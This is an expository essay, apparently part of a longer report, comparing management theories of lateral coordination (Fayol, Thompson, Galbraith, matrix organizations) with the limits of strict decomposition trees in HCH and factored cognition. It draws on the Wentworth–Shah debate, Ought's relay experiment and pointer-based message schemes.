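A decomposition tree loses little by forbidding sideways communication only if someone can settle the interfaces before the work starts and nothing later upsets them. In the transit system example, one grandchild forecasts ridership and another, in a different branch, estimates maintenance costs. The worker at the top could tell the cost branch to assume 40,000 passengers a day, but if the forecaster then arrived at 80,000, the estimate would be useless.

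Parnas's approach suggests asking instead for the cost as a formula that takes the number of passengers as an input. The estimator can then work without the forecast, and nobody has to redo the estimate when the forecast changes. Critics of factored cognition doubt that hard questions offer many such clean interfaces. It works here because the worker at the top already knew that the number of passengers connected the two tasks. If the forecaster discovers that most passengers are schoolchildren who all travel at eight in the morning, the city will need far more vehicles to carry the same number of people, but the formula doesn't account for when people travel.

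## How do organizations authorise sideways links and keep the hierarchy?

Parnas's way of avoiding conversation requires somebody to foresee how two tasks will affect each other. When nobody has, a company can send the question up the hierarchy and back down, or let the people doing the tasks talk directly. Management writers have long looked for ways to allow such talk while keeping the hierarchy. Their arrangements range from a quick conversation that a boss hears about afterwards to a structure in which employees have two bosses.

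### Fayol's gangplank

Henri Fayol, a French mining engineer who ran a large company, published his principles of management in 1916. Two of them describe a strict hierarchy: unity of command, which means that each employee takes orders from only one superior, and the scalar chain, which is the line of superiors from the top of the organization to the bottom. Companies that took the chain literally made departments deal with each other only through their managers. HRM Guide, a website on personnel management, compares this to a game of pass the parcel, in which each department's workload grows as items travel up and down.

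Fayol proposed the gangplank, which lets two officials in different branches deal with each other directly if their immediate superiors have authorised it. They must tell those superiors at once what they have agreed. If they can't agree, or a superior objects, the matter returns to the chain of command.

Suppose two officials are each five levels below the director, and one has a question for the other. Along the chain, the question goes up five steps and down five, and the answer comes back the same way, which makes 20 steps with nine people handling the matter in each direction. With a gangplank, the officials exchange two messages and each sends one report upward. That makes four messages, and seven of the nine intermediaries never hear of the matter. The saving shrinks as the two people get closer on the chart. If they have the same boss, relaying a question and its answer through her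 also takes four messages, so the gangplank saves none. But with the gangplank she doesn't have to write any of them, and nobody has to wait for her.

According to Reshef's *Henri Fayol*, a university lecturer's summary, Fayol thought it was a mistake to leave the line of authority needlessly, and a greater mistake to follow it when doing so harms the business. He thought an employee who cannot consult his superior should do what the general interest requires. He added that employees would dare to do this only if their superiors had set an example.

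The reports keep the hierarchy informed, but people may be tempted to skip them. In the early 1960s, George Strauss studied purchasing agents, who often came into conflict with other departments, especially engineering. He found that the effective ones relied on friendship and exchanged favours, and were reluctant to appeal to the boss or ask for anything in writing.

### Thompson's three kinds of interdependence

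How much contact two departments need depends on how their work connects. In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence and matched each with a method of coordination.

| Interdependence | How the units' work connects | Example | Method of coordination | How superiors judge the units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Each contributes to the whole, but neither uses the other's work | Two branches of a bank | Standard rules | Whether they follow the rules |
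| Sequential | One unit's output is the other's input | A parts workshop and an assembly line | A plan or schedule | Whether they fill their quotas |
| Reciprocal | Each unit's output is the other's input | An airline's flight crews and its mechanics | Mutual adjustment: exchanging new information as they work | How much confidence the other units have in them |

Coordinating by rules takes the least communication, and coordinating by mutual adjustment takes the most. Thompson therefore expected organizations to put reciprocally dependent people together first, in small local groups with some freedom to run themselves. They would group sequentially dependent people next, and group people by similar work last.

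Some dependencies will still cross the boundaries. Thompson predicted that organizations would use committees for the remaining sequential dependencies and task forces or project groups for the remaining reciprocal ones (Nickols, 2019, *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*). When a rule applies to several groups, he expected organizations to appoint people to liaise between those groups and whoever makes the rule. Thompson reasoned out these predictions for others to test. They propose a kind of contact for each situation, whereas the coordination requirements that Cataldo and Herbsleb later calculated show only that two people need to talk.

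In the transit example, the cost estimate needs the ridership forecast, so the dependence is sequential. If the running costs then determine the fare, and the fare affects ridership, the dependence becomes reciprocal.

The last column of the table matters for supervision. A superior can compare a unit's work with a rule or schedule written beforehand. When two units adjust to each other as they go, she has no such standard and relies on what they think of each other.

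### When the exceptions overload the boss

Jay Galbraith explained why the hierarchy cannot handle all the links that Thompson said organizations need. He set out his theory in a 1973 book and summarised it in *Organization Design* (1974), building on Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human thinking. Galbraith defined uncertainty as the difference between the information a task requires and what the organization already has. The greater the uncertainty, the more information people have to exchange while doing the work.

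An organization starts with rules, which let people act without consulting anyone. No set of rules covers everything, which is why workers can bring a post office to a standstill by following theirs exactly. When the rules don't cover a case, employees refer it to their superior. Galbraith called these cases exceptions. Managers can reduce the number of exceptions by setting targets and letting people choose how to meet them. But as uncertainty grows, employees refer more exceptions upward, until the people at the top can't handle them all.

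For example, suppose a factory director has four departments, and each of the six pairs sends her two disputes a week. She needs an hour and a half to settle each one, so they take 18 hours. Then customers start changing their orders at short notice, and each pair sends five a week. The 30 disputes now take 45 hours, which is more than her working week.

According to Galbraith, an organization can reduce its need to exchange information by adding slack or creating self-contained tasks, or increase its capacity to do so with better vertical information systems or lateral relations.

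- Slack means asking for less, for example by promising later delivery dates or holding more stock. A late part then causes no dispute because nobody needs it yet. Customers wait longer, and the stock costs money.
- Self-contained tasks give each group all the skills it needs for its own product, so it rarely has to ask another group for anything. The company may then need four part-time electricians where one full-time specialist used to serve everybody.
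- Better vertical information systems help superiors decide faster, with assistants, clerks or computers that collect and summarise the facts. These cost money, and somebody has to know in advance which facts to collect.
- Lateral relations move the decision down to the people who have the information, by letting them deal with one another across departments.

According to Galbraith, an organization that makes no choice gets slack anyway, because its work arrives late or over budget.

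Lateral relations shift the work of settling disputes to the department heads rather than remove it. If the factory's department heads settled 27 of the 30 disputes themselves, the director would be left with four and a half hours of disputes a week. But each dispute the heads settled would occupy two people. If it took them as long as it took her, they would spend 81 hours between them on what used to take her 40.5, or about 20 hours a week for each head. The company gains because the heads can work at the same time and already know the details.

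### Galbraith's ladder

Galbraith ranked the forms of lateral relations by the resources they require and advised organizations to go only as far up the ranking as their uncertainty requires. In the least demanding form, two managers who share a problem contact each other directly. This is Fayol's gangplank, though Galbraith recommends it because it relieves overloaded top managers. If two departments need each other constantly, the organization can appoint a liaison, such as an engineer who works in the factory and answers its questions about the designs.

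Problems that involve several departments need a group. A task force brings together people from each department and dissolves when it has solved the problem, while a team is permanent. If a team can't agree, the organization can appoint an integrator to lead it to a decision. Integrators, who often have titles like product manager, have no authority over the members at first. Galbraith's next step gives them some, such as a say over budgets, and his last step is the matrix, in which some employees report to two superiors. Each step adds to the earlier ones, so a company with a matrix still uses direct contact and task forces.

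Daft and Lengel (1986) argued that a major problem for managers is lack of clarity, not just lack of information, because departments can have the same data and interpret it differently. A sales report can show the factory that orders fell by a tenth, but sales and the factory may need a conversation to agree on whether the price or the product is to blame. More reports to the director would not settle that question. This strengthens the case for lateral contact and suggests that written messages are a poor substitute for some of it.

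### What did the better companies do?

The best-known early evidence on these questions comes from Lawrence and Lorsch's *Organization and environment* (1967), which compared ten American companies: six making plastics, two making packaged food and two making containers. Plastics was the least predictable of the three industries, because its products and scientific knowledge changed quickly, and containers was the most stable.

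Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch used questionnaires and interviews with managers to measure differentiation and integration. Differentiation was how far departments such as research, sales and production differed in their goals, time horizons, formality and ways of dealing with colleagues. Integration was how well the departments worked together, according to the managers. They measured uncertainty by asking managers how clear their information was, how well they understood cause and effect, and how long they waited to learn the results of a decision. They judged performance by profits, sales and new products.

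Differentiation and integration tend to work against each other, because people who think differently find it harder to cooperate. The best plastics companies nevertheless had a lot of both. Their researchers could think in years and their salespeople in weeks, and special departments and permanent teams brought them together. The successful container company had less differentiation and coordinated its departments mostly through the ordinary hierarchy. Galbraith drew on these results, which support his advice to use more elaborate sideways links only when necessary. The podcast Talking About Organizations places the study in the contingency school, whose members hold that the best structure depends on an organization's circumstances.

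In *Lessons from Paul R. Lawrence and Jay W. Lorsch*, a collection of quotations on a personal blog, Buteau adds that integrators in the more successful companies owed their influence more to competence and knowledge than to formal position. But competence may not be enough. Tom Harris, the respected engineer whose task force got stuck, was very competent but lacked his colleagues' trust.

Ten companies is a small sample, and the food and container industries each had only one better performer to compare with one worse performer. Managers at a profitable company may also describe their colleagues as cooperative because business is good. In 1973, Henry Tosi, Ramon Aldag and Ronald Storey tested the uncertainty questionnaire on managers elsewhere. They found that it was unreliable and that its scores matched poorly with measures of how much sales and technology had fluctuated.

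### Two bosses

Of the ways to authorise sideways links, only the matrix breaks Fayol's rule that each employee has one superior. Roffey Park Institute's *Living in a Matrix* (2015) quotes a definition of a matrix as any organization with a multiple command system and the support mechanisms and culture that go with it. In a company of 100 people where everyone except the head has one boss, there are 99 reporting lines. If 40 of those employees get a second boss, there are 139, and the chart is no longer a tree.

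PMI's *The Matrix Organization* describes how the aerospace industry came to use the matrix structure. Its firms had many complex but not very large projects, each needing several disciplines. Top managers wanted a single person responsible for each project, but did not want to pay for every project to become "a little empire of its own". So an engineer stayed in the department for her speciality and also worked for a project manager.

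Critics soon objected to the matrix, and PMI's *Shifting gears to matrix* reports their complaint that without unity of command, decisions suffer, responsibility is dispersed, and accountability becomes extremely difficult to pin down. This can happen even though one person now answers for the project. When an engineer's work is late, the project manager can blame the department head for lending her to somebody else, and the department head can blame the project manager's plan.

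In the late 1970s, Stanley Davis and Paul Lawrence described problems with the matrix, including power struggles between the two sets of managers, confusion over who was in charge, and high overhead costs. Some companies mistook the matrix for a rule that groups must decide everything. In others, decisions stalled because managers had to clear every step with both sides or sent each disagreement up to the top. Sending disagreements up brings back the overload that Galbraith's ladder is meant to relieve. Davis and Lawrence thought managers could prevent or treat most of these problems, but advised companies not to adopt a matrix unless they needed one.

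An article in McKinsey Quarterly, based on research that began in 1977, judged that the matrix "often bogs down hopelessly in practice". *Matrix management of projects and power struggles* (1994), a case study of a research laboratory, examined the hypothesis that people in a matrix come to disagree about its rules and stop following them, which threatens the division of power that the matrix depends on.

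Better evidence suggests that the division of power between managers matters. Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen examined 86 research and development teams in nine organizations in 1985. Teams did better when the project manager and the department head had about equal influence over pay and promotion. They did best when the project manager had more influence in the organization and the department head had more influence over the technical details of the work. These are correlations based on how team members perceived their managers' influence.

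Companies still use matrix structures, and complaints about them continue. Kleinbaum's BigCo, whose job functions cut across its business units, had a structure of this general kind. *Lost in the Matrix Organization* (2021), a survey by the consultancy Vantage Partners, repeats the joke that in a matrix "everyone can say 'no' and no one can say 'yes.'" Only 11% of respondents from highly matrixed companies said that the goals and incentives of their company's units were completely aligned. However, Vantage Partners advises companies on such problems, and complete alignment is a demanding standard for any large organization.

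### Time, responsibility and records

The rungs differ in how much time they take, who answers for the result, and what a superior can find out later. Galbraith ranked the rungs by cost, so the entries on records are inferences from how each arrangement works.

| Rung | Cost in time | Who answers for the result | What a superior can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contact | Minutes for two people, plus their reports | Each person, to their own boss | The reports, if the two people make them |
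| Liaison role | Part or all of one job | The department heads, since the liaison can only advise | The liaison's correspondence |
| Task force | Meetings until the problem is solved | The members jointly, though each also answers to a department | Minutes and a final recommendation |
| Permanent team | Meetings with no end date | The members jointly, or the integrator if there is one | Minutes and decisions |
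| Matrix | A second boss for many employees, and disputes between bosses | Two bosses, who can blame each other | Two sets of plans, budgets and appraisals |

More paperwork doesn't mean clearer responsibility. A matrix produces the most documents, but each boss sees only one set, and only someone above both bosses can compare the two. Direct contact blurs responsibility least, yet it may leave no record. Minutes of group meetings fall between these in how much they record, usually covering what the group decided but not who persuaded whom informally beforehand.

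Fayol's double report lets superiors notice a misunderstanding by comparing the two officials' accounts of the agreement, provided the officials report separately. This fails if the officials have agreed on what to leave out, as the men in the Bank Wiring room did when they smoothed their production figures. A liaison officer leaves a fuller record because every question passes through one person, but that person becomes a broker who can attend to only so many questions.

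Email makes the gangplank easier to use. If the two officials copy in their superiors when they write to each other, the emails serve as the record and nobody has to write a report. The superiors can read the emails later or check only a sample, so work doesn't stop as it does when a boss has to relay every message. They can also ignore the emails, and a superior with fifty subordinates who all copy her in probably will.

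## What does a decomposition tree lose when siblings cannot talk?

A strict decomposition tree has no gangplanks, liaisons or task forces, so what one child learns can reach its sibling only if their parent passes it on. How much is lost depends on what the siblings would have told each other.

### Customer numbers with letters

Suppose a parent wants a program that lets shop staff look up customers, and splits the job among three children. The first designs the database for customer records. The second writes the server, which receives requests and fetches records from the database. The third writes the client, the program staff see on their screens. The parent tells all three that every customer has a number.

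Partway through, the database worker finds that the company once bought a rival, and that both firms had numbered their customers from 1. The simplest fix is to put a letter in front of each number, so that the two customers numbered 20417 become A20417 and B20417. By then the server worker has written code that stores customer numbers as integers, and the client worker has built a form that accepts only digits.

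This is a clash of assumptions. All three workers did sensible work, and each part would pass its own tests, but the parts don't fit together because the parent unknowingly left the format open. Identical copies have some protection against this because they tend to fill the same gap in the same way, as the server and client workers did here. That protection fails when one copy reads something the others haven't.

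The same clash causes more rework when the workers learn of it late. Suppose each job takes ten hours, the database worker finds the problem after four, and the other two must redo a quarter of whatever they have done when they hear about it. If the database worker messages them right away, they each redo one hour of work. If they don't hear until the parent assembles the finished parts, they each have two and a half hours to redo, and the repairs start only after the tenth hour. In weak HCH the server and client workers have disappeared by then, so the parent has to give the repairs to new workers, who must first read code they have never seen. If the parent doesn't test the program on a customer of the old rival, it may not notice the clash at all.

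The tree also loses help that nobody knew to ask for. Say the client should let staff search by surname. The database worker has already built a fast index of surnames, but it doesn't know that the client needs one, and the client worker doesn't know that the index exists. The client therefore downloads the whole customer list and searches it slowly. Nothing clashes, and the program works. Two colleagues in an office might discover the overlap over coffee. Letting the workers send messages wouldn't guarantee that they would discover it, though, since the students in Stasser and Titus's groups could talk freely and still seldom made good use of what only one of them knew.

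Finally, workers who cannot talk repeat each other's work. All three need to check whether a customer number is valid, so each writes a routine for it. The waste is small here, but if the client's routine accepts a lower-case "a" and the server's rejects it, the repetition has caused a new clash.

Coding agents that work in parallel have similar problems. Sarkar's agents duplicated one another's tasks, and many agents in CooperBench began writing code before they had coordinated.

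A parent can prevent some of this by specifying more, but it can only specify the connections it has thought of. *How to partition teams to move fast?*, a written debate between two people about how to divide up projects, includes a joke about this. A worker wants to check his plans with another team. His manager replies that the two teams only need to make sure their widgets "zorble" together, so there is nothing else to discuss. The worker considers buying a giant zorble-testing machine that will shake the whole office building, since the teams' agreement doesn't rule it out.

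The other participant defends looking for narrow connections between teams because they give the designer of each part more freedom to try unusual solutions. They eventually largely agree that the people whose tasks affect each other most should have the best means of talking. The sceptic adds that in unfamiliar work, managers should expect to keep moving those links as they learn where the dependencies are. A parent in a strict tree can only ask new questions, not move the links.

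### Answering the same question thousands of times

In a deep tree, repeated work can become the largest of these losses, though it looks like the least serious. In a discussion of Christiano's HCH proposal, a commenter called Vaniver imagined a copy of a person trying to prove a mathematical conjecture. The copy decides that it could do so with lemmas A, B and C (smaller results that help to prove a larger one), and asks for a proof of each. The copy that receives A decides that it needs three smaller lemmas, and so on. Vaniver pointed out that the tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times, because workers in many branches needed it.

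For example, suppose the worker at the top asks two questions, and the two workers who receive them both need answers to the same two smaller questions. If this pattern continues for ten levels, there are only 20 distinct questions, two on each level. But the number of workers doubles with every level, from 2 to 1,024, for a total of 2,046 calls. On the lowest level, 512 workers answer each of the two questions.

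| Levels below the top | Distinct questions | Calls in a strict tree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 10 | 62 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 40 | 2,097,150 |

If siblings could talk, 20 calls would be enough. One of the two workers on the first level would ask both questions on the second level and give its sibling the answers, and one worker in each later pair would do the same. This works only if the siblings notice that they need the same answers, and only because the example is so regular. In the transit system example, the ridership forecaster and the maintenance estimator may both need to know how fast the city is growing, but they have different parents. A link between siblings wouldn't help them, but a store of past answers that every worker could consult would.

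A tree that split the problem differently might avoid the waste in this example, but mathematicians have shown that for some problems no tree can avoid it. Their result concerns resolution, a simple method for proving that a list of conditions can't all be true together. Each condition is a set of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. Suppose one condition is that it is raining or the road is dry, and another is that it is not raining or the match is on. Whether or not it is raining, it follows that the road is dry or the match is on. A resolution proof keeps combining conditions in this way until it reaches a contradiction.

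An ordinary resolution proof can reuse any line it has derived, but a tree-like proof must derive a line again from the beginning each time it is needed. In a 2004 paper cited in *Width and size of regular resolution proofs* (2012), Eli Ben-Sasson, Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson showed that for some families of problems, even the shortest tree-like proof is exponentially longer than a proof that reuses its lines. They called their result near optimal, meaning that the gap can hardly be any larger.

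The comparison with a decomposition tree is loose. A parent can use a child's answer any number of times, so the restriction on reuse applies only between branches. Ben-Sasson and his colleagues were also looking for problems that make the gap large, whereas many practical questions have subquestions that barely overlap. Tree-like resolution can still prove everything that ordinary resolution can, so the loss on their problems is extra time and money.

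That loss doesn't matter in ideal HCH, which assumes unlimited labour. It also matters much less in iterated amplification, because the trained model answers a familiar lemma directly instead of starting a new subtree for it. But a system that runs as a tree has to carry out every call. In the same discussion of HCH, one optimistic participant guessed that a ten-level tree, in which everyone has a day to think and can ask ten questions, could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if its messages could contain pointers. Such a tree has 1,111,111,111 workers, who would work for about three million years in total. A student can learn the same material in several years, and presumably many of the billion workers would be learning the same calculus in different branches.

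### Are clean divisions rare?

How serious these losses are depends on how often a hard problem divides into parts that barely affect one another. In 2022, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that this is uncommon, in a post he described as a deliberately uncharitable rant. He said his considered opinions were usually kinder, but many of the people who replied took the argument seriously.

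Wentworth's main claim is that good interfaces are scarce. He argues that people find it hard to divide a problem neatly unless somebody has already found the division, and that anyone who could do it reliably would make a lot of money. He thinks people with experience of an ordinary company would find this obvious. He also doubts that bad intentions explain why large organizations work badly, because most people in them are decent and trying to help.

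One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner doesn't know the law, and her lawyer doesn't know what she wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a legal expert would usually write a much better contract than the two of them together. He admits that some work divides well, such as production lines and goods sold in competitive markets, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about problems that involve the outside world. But a decomposition tree has to divide each subproblem in turn, and a single subproblem that people can't divide may ruin the whole answer.

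Figures quoted in *How to partition teams to move fast?* support the idea that interfaces are expensive even when a division exists. They come from *Industrial Megaprojects*, a book by a consultant with a database of 13,000 industrial projects. A $2 billion extension to a plant that liquefies natural gas needs a core management team of 20 to 35 people, and building two new units instead of one doesn't require a larger team. A chemical complex of the same price that uses new technology will probably consist of at least two subprojects, which adds 10 to 12 people to the core team. The book also describes how Boeing designed its 777 airliner in the 1990s, when, according to Wikipedia, as many as 240 teams worked at once. Each team had an integration manager, whose whole job was to find out how its changes would affect the others. (The participant who quotes this wonders whether the arrangement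 was efficient or merely bloated.)

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Wentworth from his own experience of engineering teams. He accepts that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could alone. He says they do this by "explaining things to each other constantly" until their understandings of the task overlap heavily. They have to because every division of the work leaves out something that matters. At his last job, he often checked laser specifications and sketched algorithms on the same project. He wasn't the best person for either task, but sometimes the best solution to a laser problem is a different algorithm.

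Byrnes argues that one can't replace those ten people with 100 who each spend a tenth of the time. This is plausible because each person would have 99 colleagues instead of 9 and a tenth as many hours, leaving about 1/110 as much time for each colleague. A strict tree avoids this problem by removing the conversations between colleagues, but if Byrnes is right, those conversations were what made the team better than its individual members.

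Wei Dai, a computer scientist who also writes about AI safety, objected that companies differ from HCH in two important ways. Employees have different interests, even when most of them consciously want to help, and they are expensive, so a company has to economise on coordinators. Economists' explanations of why firms exist and why markets fail depend on people wanting different things. If those explanations are right, most of the inefficiencies they describe should disappear among copies that share a goal.

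Wentworth replied that if a lack of coordinators were the main problem, companies would spend far more of their budgets on them than they do. He allowed that managers might hire too few because coordinators would be rivals for influence. He also said he had worked at startups of about 20 people who all seemed to want the same thing but still had plenty of coordination problems.

Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another completely, yet they often spent hours each week negotiating which outings were safe enough. They then agreed that everybody could do as they liked if they calculated their risk of infection and paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance. The negotiations almost stopped. The housemates had struggled because nobody could easily tell how much an outing was worth to one person or how much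 it burdened another, and sharing a goal didn't solve that.

Wei Dai answered that laborious work isn't necessarily a problem when labour is free and unlimited, though he was fairly sceptical about HCH himself and mainly thought that Wentworth was too confident. His answer deals well with repeated work, and partly with late discovery, since a parent with unlimited workers can have the server rewritten. It helps less with the surname index, because a thousand extra workers in the client's branch would know no more about the index than the first one did.

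Rohin Shah, a researcher in the same field, was also more hopeful than Wentworth. He expected less politics among identical agents. He also argued that designers could develop an elaborate protocol for how workers ask, answer and report, and that every copy of the model could follow it, whereas a company has to teach its procedures to each employee. Finally, he argued that if each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, which might have strategies that no human organization can use.

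Wentworth accepted the argument about protocols, but said that if the whole plan depends on it, it should be central to the proposals and researchers should already be testing it on people. He didn't accept the argument about scale, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah agreed that size helps only if a small group at least slightly outperforms one person, but was fairly confident that small real teams do.

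A good protocol would prevent some of the losses in the database example. If every worker had to list its assumptions with its answer, the parent could see that two children had assumed digits and one had used letters. But the parent would see this only after all three had finished, and workers are unlikely to list "no surname index available" as an assumption.

Wentworth and Shah each imagined groups of copies of themselves that would work, and neither described a strict tree. Wentworth thought a small team of his copies would do far better than he could alone. He pictured a larger number forming small teams that worked together in person, with online forums connecting the teams and rewards for solving particular problems. Shah thought his copies would need time to get used to their protocol and adapt it to their needs. So both were optimistic about groups whose members can keep learning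 from one another, which workers who answer a single question and disappear cannot do.

### Ten minutes each

The two sides also disagreed about an experiment that Ought ran between September and November 2018, based on an idea by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, describes the experiment, a game in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a computer program. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

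The first player had ten minutes to work on the problem, making notes in a shared document and writing code in a shared editor. Then the next player took over both. The relay continued until somebody computed the correct answer, which the website could check automatically. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem.

The players spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. They took 288 turns, an average of about seven turns and 72 minutes per problem, which is as long as many of them would have needed alone. But the time was unevenly spread, and only 25 of the problems had more than five players, while the longest relay had 41.

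Those 41 players were working on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. They made substantial progress, but a mistake in one line of the code was still there when the last player finished, after almost seven hours of combined work. Goldhaber and Evans think the problem was too large and complicated for anyone to easily find the bug in ten minutes. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001, which still counted as unsolved.

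One player later said that sometimes the notes were ten pages long, and reading them and the problem took up the whole turn. The player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Finding a bug was much harder to split off this way, because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

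A participant gave Wentworth a harsher account, in which the notes were mostly useless, people repeated one another's work, and eventually somebody would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Supposedly it was often the same person. If so, we can learn little about dividing problems even from some of the successes. Wentworth thought that the official write-up basically matched this account, and that anyone familiar with companies would expect the failure.

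Goldhaber and Evans drew a weaker conclusion. They had not rigorously compared their players with people working alone, and the players were new to the game and might have developed better strategies with practice. Some had already begun to do so by labelling or crossing out notes so that later players knew what to skip, or by using a turn to tidy the document. Goldhaber's own lesson was to decide first what each part of a strategy should return to whoever asked for it, which is close to Parnas's advice about interfaces.

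Before anyone played, Shah guessed that a relay would be more than 50 times slower than one person on a problem suggested for the game. The problem would have taken one person about five hours, so the relay would need over 250 hours and 1,500 players. He would have been significantly more optimistic if each player had half an hour, even on somewhat harder problems. If a player needs eight minutes to catch up, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for new work, or 20% of the turn, while a half-hour turn leaves 22 minutes, or 73%.

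The game tested a chain of notes, whereas a decomposition tree has branches. In 2019 Ought ran other experiments with software called Mosaic, which arranged tasks in a tree and showed each worker only its own part. Relay players, by contrast, could see everything earlier players had written but didn't have time to absorb it. Their failures are therefore stronger evidence against very short turns than against a ban on messages between siblings. They also suggest a limit to what such messages could achieve, since every later player could see the faulty line in Pandigital Step Numbers and none of them corrected it.

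## Can messages relayed by the parent replace sibling messages?

A parent can pass information between siblings by copying a line from one child's answer into its next question to another. How well this works depends on whether a child can answer more than once and how much the parent has to read before passing anything on.

### Asking again in weak HCH

A child in weak HCH can't ask its parent something and then carry on, but it can use its one answer to say what it lacks. In the discussion of Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Vaniver, who worried about repeated lemmas, suggested that a copy could report that it didn't know how to make progress on its subproblem. The parent can then ask again and supply what was missing. In the customer database example, this might go as follows:

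1. The parent asks three workers for the database, the server and the client, and tells each that every customer has a number.
2. The database worker finds that the two merged firms used the same numbers. It returns its notes and a request: "I need to know whether the server and the client can handle a customer number that starts with a letter."
3. The parent waits for the server and client workers to return their code, because it has no way to interrupt them.
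4. It gives the code to a new worker and asks whether the program would accept A20417. The worker replies that the server stores customer numbers as integers and the client's form accepts only digits.
5. The parent puts the database question to another new worker, with the notes and this reply attached, and asks two more to change the server and the client.

This takes seven workers instead of three, and each of the four extra workers has to start by reading someone else's notes or code. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* proposes a similar arrangement for human workers, in which a new person takes over each time a subquestion comes back. Ought acknowledges that this loses whatever the earlier person had in mind, but thinks the loss is probably acceptable if workers can leave notes. The relay game with Project Euler problems gives some reason for doubt, since reading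 the notes sometimes used up a player's whole turn.

The parent can shorten the wait in step 3 by giving out smaller jobs. With the same timings as before, if every child must report after three, six and nine hours, the server and client workers hear the news at hour six. Each redoes an hour and a half of work. They would redo one hour if siblings could write to each other, and two and a half if nobody told them until the end. But the parent has to read about 12 reports instead of three.

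Two children can also wait for each other. The database worker may want to know what the server can store before it picks a format, while the server worker wants to know the format first. Vaniver suggested attaching to each question a record of how the problem had been divided so far, so that a copy could recognise such a loop. In a strict tree, the parent still has to break the loop by choosing a format, though it knows less about formats than either child.

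### Pointers and follow-up messages

Strong HCH removes the need to replace a child after every answer. It also lets workers use pointers to pass on things they haven't read. In Ought's notation, a worker can put part of a question in square brackets, as in "What is [300] * [5019]?" The next worker sees "What is #1 * #2?" and can open #2 to find 5019, or pass #2 to someone else without opening it.

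Pointers let workers handle objects that are too big for any one of them. A worker with fifteen minutes can't receive a list of a million items, but it can receive a pointer to the list. It can read a book by opening the first few sentences, which come with a pointer to the next few.

Pointers can refer to agents as well as data. In Ought's scheme, a parent that creates an agent gets a pointer to it, @1. When the parent sends @1 a question, it gets back an answer and a new pointer, @2, which refers to the agent as it is after answering. In Ought's example, the parent asks @1 for the size of an American football field and then asks @2, "What about a soccer field?" Only an agent that remembers the first question could understand the second.

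A message can contain pointers to agents too, so a parent could ask one agent to let two others debate a question and report their arguments. It could also send the database worker a pointer to the server worker and tell them to settle the format. This is close to Fayol's gangplank. The parent authorises the contact and hears the result, but it doesn't carry every message. (Some descriptions of strong HCH go further and let agents talk directly and share a memory, so that siblings need no relay. Ought's version is stricter.)

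### Which version of the sibling remembers?

Unlike two officials on a gangplank, siblings in Ought's scheme don't both remember the conversation. Ought treats agents as functional data structures, which can't be changed, so sending an agent a message produces a new version and leaves the old one as it was.

Suppose the parent has a pointer to Server 1, the server worker as it was when it returned its code, and gives a copy to the database worker. The database worker asks Server 1 whether it could store the customer number A20417, and they agree that the server will store customer numbers as text instead of integers. The database worker now has a pointer to Server 2, which remembers the agreement. The parent still has its pointer to Server 1, which has no record of the agreement, so if the parent tells Server 1 to finish the job, it will go on using integers.

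In effect, the database worker has created a copy of its sibling as its own child. The database worker learns from the exchange, but the sibling that the parent is working with does not. Mutual adjustment in Thompson's sense requires each side to change its work in response to the other. For that to happen, the database worker has to return the pointer to Server 2 with its answer, and the parent has to continue with Server 2 instead of Server 1.

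When several children consult the same sibling, each creates a separate version of it. If the client worker also questions Server 1 about a surname search, the new version knows about the search but not the letters, and no version knows both. The parent can go back to relaying and tell one version what the other learned, or it can make the children take turns, giving each one the version the previous child left. If seven siblings consult an eighth in turn, the last has to wait for six conversations to finish.

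Ought chose this design because it makes each worker's duty easy to state: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." Ought argues that if a worker could change distant parts of the tree without going through its parent, it would be less clear how the worker should behave. Christiano has defended the same choice for his own design, arguing that when any worker can alter shared data, every part of the system needs its own rules about who may change what, and the agents would have to know all those rules from the start.

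Nobody can return a person to an earlier state of mind and question her again from there, so Ought lets different people answer messages to the same pointer and relies on the written workspace to put them in roughly the same frame of mind. Language models fit this scheme better, because software can save the text a model has seen and resume from it as often as necessary.

### The cost of relaying

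Suppose eight siblings need to keep one another informed over three rounds, each writing one 500-token message per round. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit language models read and write.) The siblings write 8 × 3 × 500 = 12,000 tokens. If the parent reads every message and copies it to the other seven siblings, it reads 12,000 tokens and writes 7 × 12,000 = 84,000.

| Arrangement | Parent reads | Parent writes | Siblings read |
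|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings write to each other directly | Nothing | Nothing | 84,000 tokens |
| Parent copies every message | 12,000 tokens | 84,000 tokens | 84,000 tokens |
| Parent forwards pointers | Up to 12,000 tokens | 168 pointers | Up to 84,000 tokens |

With pointers, the parent forwards 8 × 7 × 3 = 168 short references, and the siblings open the ones they want. The siblings read less only if they leave some messages unopened.

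Copying takes more tokens in weak HCH, because each round has new workers who need the earlier rounds repeated. The parent writes at least 168,000 tokens, twice as many as before, even if it doesn't remind each worker what its own predecessor wrote.

Just reading 12,000 tokens, or about 9,000 words, would take a person 36 minutes at 250 words a minute, and Ought's workers have 15. Language models read much faster, but the amount the parent has to write grows with the square of the number of children. With 100 children, the parent would read 150,000 tokens and write almost 15 million.

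The parent can write much less by merging each round's eight messages into one 500-token summary and sending it to everyone. If software handles the copying, the parent writes only 1,500 tokens. But the parent still has to read everything and, like any busy broker, may leave out the one condition that a sibling needed.

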